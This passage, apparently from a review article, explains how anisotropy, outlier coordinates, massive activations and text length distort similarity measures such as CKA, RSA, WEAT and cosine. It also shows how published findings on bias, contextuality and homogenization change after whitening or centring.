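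CKA has a baseline problem too. For two unrelated representations with effective dimension $D$, ordinary CKA averages about $D/(D+n)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.01 if $D$ is 10 and 0.80 if whitening has raised $D$ to 4,096. So a researcher who whitens first to remove a dominant direction can get a high score for unrelated representations. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes an estimator that avoids this bias by leaving out each input's dot product with itself.

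### A few inputs can determine CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens to CKA when some of the vectors move. They compare a centred set of vectors with a copy in which every vector outside a subset $S$ has moved a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

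$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m_S\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt D,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of vectors in $S$, $m_S$ is their mean and $D$ is the effective dimension of the original set. Nearly all the variance in the copy ends up along the line between the two groups, so CKA measures only how well the original separates the same groups. If $S$ is a single vector of typical length among 10,000, and $D$ is 25, the limit is 0.0005.

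They tested this with 10,000 random points from each of two neighbouring 1,000-dimensional cubes. Moving one cube away from the other quickly lowered CKA to below 0.2, although each cube kept its shape. The formula gives a limit of 0.11. In a trained image classifier, they moved the representations of all pictures in one class in a direction that didn't affect how well a linear classifier could separate the classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, while a single linear classifier could still label over 90% of the pictures correctly in both versions. Moving the representation of one picture out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, though it had to move much farther.

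RSA on ranked Euclidean distances is much less sensitive to single outliers, because moving one of 10,000 vectors changes only 0.02% of the pairwise distances and no distance can rise above the top rank.

Davari and colleagues also trained an image network to have whatever CKA scores they chose between its layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% when they made all layers look alike to CKA, and 85.4% when they made them look different. This shows that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar CKA scores, but they acknowledge that such changes need not occur in ordinary training.

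A similar effect occurs in large image networks. Earlier work had found long blocks of consecutive layers whose CKA scores with one another were close to 1. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a few dominant data points, inputs with much longer vectors than the rest. In one network the dominant pictures had blue backgrounds, and in another with the same design they had white ones. Removing the 10% most dominant pictures eliminated the block in all three networks they examined, and in one network removing 1% was enough. The high CKA scores were therefore evidence that the layers represented a few pictures similarly, but they gave little information about the rest.

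### Language models without their largest coordinates

The first token of a text can dominate a CKA comparison between layers of a language model. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations give this token a vector of length 2,968 from layer 2 to layer 30. If one token in 128 is a first token, the variance along that vector's direction is about 68,000, while ordinary tokens with a length of about 20 have a total variance of at most 400. CKA between any two of these layers would then be above 0.999, even if the layers arranged all other tokens completely differently. The same would apply to two different models that both have such massive activations on the first token. This could mislead methods that use CKA to find layers to merge, such as the one in *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025).

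In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate Qwen3-4B, and recomputed CKA without the largest coordinates. Before training, the middle layers of the two models had a CKA of 0.98 to 0.99, although the small model scored 24.5% on a mathematics test and the large one 82.9%. Almost any middle layer of one model matched almost any middle layer of the other by this measure.

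Yang and colleagues then removed the 1% of coordinates with the largest average magnitude from each model. The best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth, and the last layers matched only weakly, at 0.38. After the two models' vectors were mapped into a common space, the cosine between them fell from 0.88 to 0.29. Because CKA centres each coordinate, the removed coordinates can only have affected CKA through variation between tokens. Repeating the calculation without the first tokens would show whether that variation comes from massive activations or from rogue dimensions that vary throughout the text.

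Removing these coordinates from the training objective made the results worse. A model trained only to match the larger model's internal vectors scored 11.3% when the objective included them and 5.6% when it didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop also appeared in other versions of the method. So these coordinates can make CKA misleading and still be useful for training.

Not every model has this problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B, where activations grow gradually, it takes hundreds of components. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares layers by the cosine similarity between a token's vectors in each layer instead of by CKA. In LLaDA, a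 model that doesn't generate text strictly from left to right, some early layers looked almost identical to layers more than 15 steps later. Setting one coordinate to zero removed much of this similarity but made almost no difference in Llama-3.1-8B.

For RSA, researchers have to correct the vectors rather than the table of similarities. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) correlates different models' tables of cosines among 21 emotion vectors. It points out that subtracting the same baseline from every cosine in a table, or dividing every cosine by the same constant, can't change the result, because neither operation affects a correlation.

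In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) corrected the vectors. Parra trained 25 small models with the GPT-2 architecture on children's stories, Python, C, assembly language or machine code written as text, then used RSA with correlation distance to compare each model with brain scans of people reading 243 sentences. The table gives each group's highest score across layers.

| Training text | Not centred | Centred | Top component also removed | Top three removed |
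|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.139 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Python | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.070 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Assembly | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Machine code | 0.057 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| None (random parameters) | 0.072 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.026 |

The models trained on stories score highest throughout, so their lead doesn't depend only on a shared mean or on three dominant directions. But centring reduces their lead over the next-best group from 0.067 to 0.026, and removing three components reduces it to 0.012. Centring also moves the models with random parameters from the second-highest score to the lowest.

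Parra's machine-code models also show why agreement between models isn't enough. When trained from different starting points, these models had an average CKA of 0.86 with each other, close to the story models' 0.90, but they used only two or three effective dimensions. They also had the highest RSA scores on two other sets of brain recordings, scoring 0.29 on one of them against the story models' 0.20. Their training text contained almost no English words, so this match probably reflects something simple, such as a word's position in the sentence.

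### Whitening by noise

Neuroscientists have a version of whitening that doesn't scale down a direction just because the stimuli differ along it. An fMRI scan measures activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Some voxels are noisier than others, and neighbouring voxels share noise. Researchers first estimate each voxel's average response to each stimulus. What these responses can't explain is the residual, and its covariance $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ describes the noise. Noise normalization multiplies the response patterns by $\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, so the squared distance between patterns $b_1$ and $b_2$ becomes

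$$(b_1-b_2)^{\top}\,\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}\,(b_1-b_2).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Ordinary whitening instead uses the total covariance, which also includes the differences between stimuli. The table shows how much variance between stimuli remains along three directions after each correction.

| Variance between stimuli | Noise variance | After total whitening | After noise normalization |
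|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both corrections suppress the noisy direction in the last row. Total whitening also shrinks the strong signal in the first row until it counts only twice as much as the weak signal in the second row. Noise normalization keeps the ratio between these two signals at 100 to 1.

*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared several distance measures in simulations and four fMRI datasets, and found that noise normalization made all of them more reliable. Ritchie (2022) re-examined this with three fMRI datasets. Estimating the noise covariance still requires enough data, and *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, a scene-perception study, stabilizes the estimate by shrinking it toward a diagonal matrix,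 much as a ridge penalty does.

Noise also makes distances too large on average. Two stimuli with identical true responses have an expected squared distance of twice the noise variance. *Representational models* describes a remedy that computes the difference between the two patterns separately in two independent parts of the data, then takes the dot product of the two differences. The noise in the two parts is unrelated, so the expected dot product is zero when the true responses are identical.

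Language models have no measurement noise of this kind, since the same text normally gives the same vector, so researchers who want to use noise normalization have to decide what to treat as noise. They could use the variation in a word's vector across contexts, which amounts to the within-class covariance from the section on offsets, with each word as a class. This would scale down a rogue dimension that depends on a token's position in the text, but not one that depends on word frequency, because a word's frequency is the same in every context.

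## Studies of bias, context and language before and after correction

Several research groups have recomputed applied findings after correcting the vectors for anisotropy. Some findings disappeared or changed sign, while others stayed about the same. A model's average cosine similarity is a poor predictor of which findings will change.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, measures whether a model associates one group of words more strongly than another with, for example, pleasantness. It imitates a psychological test that times how quickly people pair such words. Let $A$ be a set of pleasant words and $B$ a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a word $w$ is

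$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

For two groups of target words, such as musical instruments $X$ and weapons $Y$, the effect size is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X \text{ and } Y \text{ together}}.$$

If two instruments have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 and two weapons have −0.02 and −0.06, the means differ by 0.12, the standard deviation is 0.063 and the effect size $d$ is 1.9. It can't exceed 2, because the standard deviation includes the difference between the groups. To get a $p$-value, researchers randomly split the target words into two groups many times and count how often the difference is larger than the real one. With $n$ words per group, these random splits give values of $d$ with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. That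 is 0.28 for 25 words per group and 0.5 for 8, so with 8 words the effect must be above 0.8 to be significant.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models, with and without ZCA whitening. The tests cover flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, European-American and African-American names (three tests), gender (three tests), mental and physical disease, and young and old people's names. For the contextual models, they averaged each word's final-layer vectors over up to 20 sentences. For the whitening, they estimated the mean and covariance from up to 100,000 words or sentences of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used a ridge of 0.001.

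Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance after whitening and 10 gained it. The table also gives the average size of the change in $d$ over the ten tests, calculated from the published results, and the rank correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings for words (WordSim-353) and sentences (STS-B). The SimCSE models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained to give different sentences dissimilar vectors.

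| Model | Average cosine | Average change in $d$ | Lost / gained significance | Word ratings | Sentence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 1.05 | 2 / 3 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0 / 1 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.51 | 3 / 2 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.58 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.48 | 0.62 | 2 / 1 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.85 → 0.81 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.39 | 0.29 | 1 / 3 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.79 |
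| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1 / 0 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| word2vec | 0.06 | 0.45 | 3 / 0 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.68 |

Whitening changed GPT-2's results most. It reversed a strong effect for instruments and weapons, from −0.87 to 1.05. Ono and colleagues count this as a gain in significance because they used a one-sided test. But the $p$-value before whitening was 0.9993, so a test in the other direction would have given a $p$-value of about 0.0007 for an association between weapons and pleasantness.

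Counting changes in significance can also understate the effect of correction. RoBERTa has the second-highest average cosine, and its significance changed on only one test, but its effect size moved by more than 0.5 on four. For example, its effect size on the science and arts test went from −0.28 to 0.50, and neither value is significant with eight words per group. Ono and colleagues report that 29 of the 70 results either changed significance or stayed significant with a shift above 0.5. Including results that shifted by more than 0.5 but were insignificant both times raises the count to 35, or half.

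Even so, RoBERTa's effect sizes changed no more than those of word2vec, which has almost no shared mean. The formula for $d$ suggests why average cosine predicts so little. Adding the same number to every cosine cancels in $s(w)$, and multiplying every cosine by the same number cancels in $d$. If all vectors contain a large constant part $c$, the approximation from the section on narrow cones gives

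$$s(w)\approx\frac{w'\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)}{c^2}+\text{a constant},$$

where $w'$ is the rest of the word's vector and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average rests of the attribute words. Both $c^2$ and the constant drop out of $d$. What remains is how far apart the two target groups lie along the offset between pleasant and unpleasant words, which is a reasonable thing to measure. A shared mean therefore does little harm to this test. A rogue dimension with large variance can do a lot, but only if the attribute words happen to differ in it.

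### Whether the corrected score is truer

There is good evidence that whitening makes measurements of GPT-2 more accurate. It more than doubled the correlation with word ratings that have nothing to do with bias. Ono and colleagues also point out that people reliably find flowers and instruments more pleasant than insects and weapons, so a model trained on human text should show the same pattern, and GPT-2 does so only after whitening.

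By the same standard, whitening made SimCSE-RoBERTa worse. The model's effect for instruments and weapons fell from 1.47 to 0.15, and its effect for mental and physical disease fell from 1.12 to −0.78. Its agreement with word ratings did not improve, and its agreement with sentence ratings got worse. There is therefore little reason to prefer the whitened score in this model. The same is true in word2vec, where the effect linking mathematics with men and the arts with women fell from 0.97 to 0.09 while agreement with ratings barely changed.

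Eight of the 12 lost results concern names and race, but they are not all independent evidence, because two of the three race tests give practically identical effect sizes in GloVe and word2vec. The raw effects could be artefacts. If African-American names are rarer in the training text, and unpleasant words are rarer than pleasant ones, a coordinate that follows word frequency would produce an apparent bias. Alternatively, whitening may have scaled down a direction that really does separate the names, as it does with any well-separated concept. Repeating the test with names of matched frequency would help decide between these explanations. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting the scores from before and after whitening, so that nobody can present a lost effect as proof that a model is unbiased.

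Their reference sample may also be a problem, because for the contextual models they estimated the mean and covariance from sentences but applied them to single words. The whitened average cosine of about 0.001 is for a sample of WikiText vectors, so the vectors for the WEAT words could still have a nonzero mean or vary more in some directions than others.

### Contextuality without five coordinates

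Ethayarajh found that in GPT-2's upper layers, a word's vectors in different contexts are hardly more similar than the vectors of random words. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the measurement on GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, then deleted the five coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine similarity in each layer.

With all coordinates included, occurrences of the same word in some layers of GPT-2 and XLNet were no more similar to each other than random words were. With the rogue dimensions deleted, they were clearly more similar than random words in every layer of every model. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that the models preserve a word's identity in all layers, instead of replacing it with context in the last ones.

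The difference recovers partly because the deletion raises its upper limit. In XLNet's layer 11, random pairs have an average cosine of 0.981, so the average for occurrences of the same word can be at most 0.019 higher. After the deletion, random pairs average 0.25 or less, which raises the limit to at least 0.75. The limit doesn't explain why the difference was about zero before the deletion. The rogue coordinates must also have varied between occurrences of the same word, which fits their sensitivity to full stops and first positions. The result doesn't show that context has little influence, since two occurrences can be far more alike than random words and still differ a great deal.

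After correction, another of Ethayarajh's measures, the similarity of words within a sentence, rose steadily from layer to layer and differed much less between models. So the finding that words in a sentence grow more similar in higher layers does not depend on the five coordinates, unlike the apparent loss of word identity.

### Longer texts look more alike

Averaging the token vectors of each text raises cosines, as the section on narrow cones explained. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show how the increase depends on the lengths of the texts. Suppose tokens vary independently around the common mean $\mu$ with total variance $V$, so that the average of $m$ tokens has variance $V/m$. For unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens,

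$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sqrt{(\lVert\mu\rVert^2+V/m)(\lVert\mu\rVert^2+V/n)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}},\qquad\rho=\frac{V}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}.$$

This rises with both lengths, whatever the texts are about.

| Average cosine of single tokens | $\rho$ | Two texts of 10 tokens | Two texts of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
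| 0.05 | 19 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Mitra and Kumar write that the effect grows with anisotropy, but they measure anisotropy with $\rho$, which falls as the shared mean gets longer. In the table, the rise is largest when the shared mean is weak but not zero, as it is in their simulation. The simulation uses 4,096 coordinates with variance 1 and a mean of length 10, so $\rho$ is 41 and the average cosine between single tokens is only 0.02.

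After centring, unrelated texts have an expected cosine of zero at any length, but the cosine between texts that share content still depends on their length. Suppose the tokens of two translations share a content vector with squared length $T$, and the remaining variance per token is $20T$. If each translation has $n$ tokens, the cosine between their mean vectors after centring is $T/(T+20T/n)$, which is 0.33 for 10 tokens and 0.83 for 100.

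Liu and Shu (2026) found in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that text length had produced most of a published result. The result came from an earlier study by Liu, which compared comments in two political forums on Reddit using averaged token vectors from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, conservatives' comments seemed to become more alike than their earlier trend predicted, while liberals' comments changed far less.

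Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the size of the reported change. (If the words were independent, the gap between the average cosine and 1 should have shrunk about fifteenfold, but it shrank threefold, so a good part of what distinguishes texts doesn't average out.) Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stayed about that long. Similarity fell as the comments got shorter and stopped falling when their length levelled off, which produced the apparent break in the trend.

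They then replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month. The random comments reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Comparing only comments of similar length reduced the difference from 4.0 to 1.1 standard deviations of the monthly scores, which is no longer significant. Centring without controlling for length gave a difference of 8.9, with a wide margin of error.

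### When centring reverses an effect

Liu and Shu also re-examined an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which people wrote short stories with or without ideas from an AI model. Doshi and Hauser found that the AI-assisted stories were more alike. With raw embeddings, Liu and Shu found the same effect in all three embedding models they tried, at 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations. When they centred the embeddings and rescaled them to length 1, the effect reversed in all three models, to between −0.2 and −0.4.

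A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are twice as many AI-assisted stories as unassisted ones, so the common mean lies closer to the AI-assisted group. After centring, two AI-assisted stories are at $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, and two unassisted ones are at $(-2,3)$ and $(-2,-3)$. The AI-assisted pair is closer together, 4 apart compared with 6. But its cosine is −0.60, lower than the unassisted pair's −0.38, because cosine ignores how near the stories are to the new origin. In the real data, the centred vectors of AI-assisted stories were shorter. Distances from each group's own mean, which centring can't change, gave the original result.

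The raw cosine was the better measure here because a large shared mean makes it vary with distance, and a claim about the range of ideas is about the distances between stories, not the angles between them.

### Languages and token counts

Comparisons between languages are prone to the length effect because the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Mitra and Kumar tested whether code models represent all programming languages in a Python-like way. They used 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They defined a language's Python proximity as its similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the other languages. In four code models, the ratio of token counts between the languages explained 52 to 75% of the variation in this score across problems.

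They conclude that Python only seemed central because its programs have the fewest tokens. But by their formula, shorter texts have lower expected cosines, so length alone should make Python look less similar to the other languages. This effect shrinks when the token counts are closer, which explains the correlation across problems but not Python's high average proximity to the other languages.

Replacing cosine with CKA, computed on tokens that appear in both versions, reduced the variation explained in CodeLlama-7B from 72% to 13% and reversed the direction of the relation. For English sentences paired with French or German ones in Mistral-7B, token counts explained 23% and 33% of the variation in cosine but less than 1% in CKA. The CKA result is uninformative because CKA averaged 0.9997 and almost never varied. This high score is also not good evidence that the model represents the languages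 alike, because some sentence pairs shared as few as three tokens, and CKA is high even for unrelated representations when there are so few inputs.

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether correcting the vectors made it easier to find translations. For each sentence in 36 languages, they picked the English sentence with the highest cosine similarity. In layer 8 of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, random pairs of sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.92, of which coordinate 588 alone contributes 0.77. The table shows how often the English sentence they picked was the correct translation.

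| Treatment | XLM-R | Multilingual BERT | Multilingual S-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 37.5% | 85.2% |
| Coordinate 588 set to zero | 53.0% | – | – |
| 18 large coordinates set to zero | 60.1% | – | – |
| Whitening | 70.0% | 45.1% | 87.4% |

Removing coordinate 588, which produces most of the average cosine, adds less than 3 points because a steady coordinate raises the cosines of right and wrong translations alike. Whitening adds nearly 20 points, but XLM-R still trails S-BERT, a version of XLM-R trained on translated sentences. Anisotropy therefore explains only some of the gap. The rest may come from something else, such as a poor match between the regions that different languages occupy. On a separate test of sentence similarity across languages, whitening helps XLM-R and slightly hurts S-BERT. These results are less reliable because each part of the test has only 250 sentence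 pairs, which is fewer sentences than XLM-R has coordinates.

Meyer and Buys compared 30 languages with very different amounts of available text in newer models. They correlated the amount of text with average cosine and with IsoScore, which isn't affected by a shared mean. A negative correlation for cosine, or a positive one for IsoScore, means that languages with less text are more anisotropic. The ranges of correlations cover three models per family.

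| Models | Cosine, middle layer | IsoScore, middle layer | Cosine, final layer | IsoScore, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −0.93 to −0.89 | 0.06 to 0.20 | −0.95 to −0.88 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 | −0.91 to −0.85 | −0.17 to 0.26 | −0.74 to −0.58 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.75 to 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.83 | −0.42 to −0.25 | 0.25 to 0.53 |

In the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, languages with less text have a stronger shared mean, but their spread is no less even. In the final layer, they have both a stronger shared mean and a less even spread, so the finding for that layer doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Amharic is an exception, which Meyer and Buys attribute to its script because Amharic shares no tokens with the other languages in the study.

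The geometry may be a symptom of poor performance rather than a cause. Of the nine models trained with a penalty on cosine, Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in average cosine, but its average test score was 25.3%, compared with 25.2% after the same training without the penalty. The largest gain from this penalty in any model was 0.4 points.

### A result that standardization left unchanged

Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, tested whether RoBERTa associates sentence patterns with meanings. People who read "He daxed her the norp" tend to think of giving, even though "daxed" and "norp" mean nothing, because the pattern usually describes a transfer. Li filled such patterns with random real words to make nonsensical sentences, then measured the Euclidean distance from the verb to four typical verbs such as "gave" and "made". The verb was closer to the one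 that fits its pattern, which suggests that RoBERTa associates the pattern itself with a meaning.

Rogue dimensions could have distorted these distances, so Li repeated the experiment with standardized vectors and got about the same result. This shows that the finding doesn't depend on one or two coordinates with a large scale. Standardizing also removes the shared mean, but Euclidean distance already cancels it.

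An unchanged result is more convincing if the correction could have changed it. In a layer where all coordinates have similar variances, standardization hardly alters the relative distances, so every finding will survive it. Correlating the distances before and after standardization would show how strong the test was. A finding that survives when the correlation is 0.5 is robust to a substantial change in how much each coordinate counts, whereas survival at 0.99 is weak evidence of robustness.

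Standardization also can't rule out a dominant direction that runs across many coordinates, or a confound that doesn't depend on scale. For example, if verbs in one pattern tend to appear at a different position in the sentence, coordinates that vary with position would still do so after standardization. Shuffling the pairing of patterns and typical verbs would give a null baseline for part of this problem, and keeping the verb's position constant across patterns would directly address the position confound.
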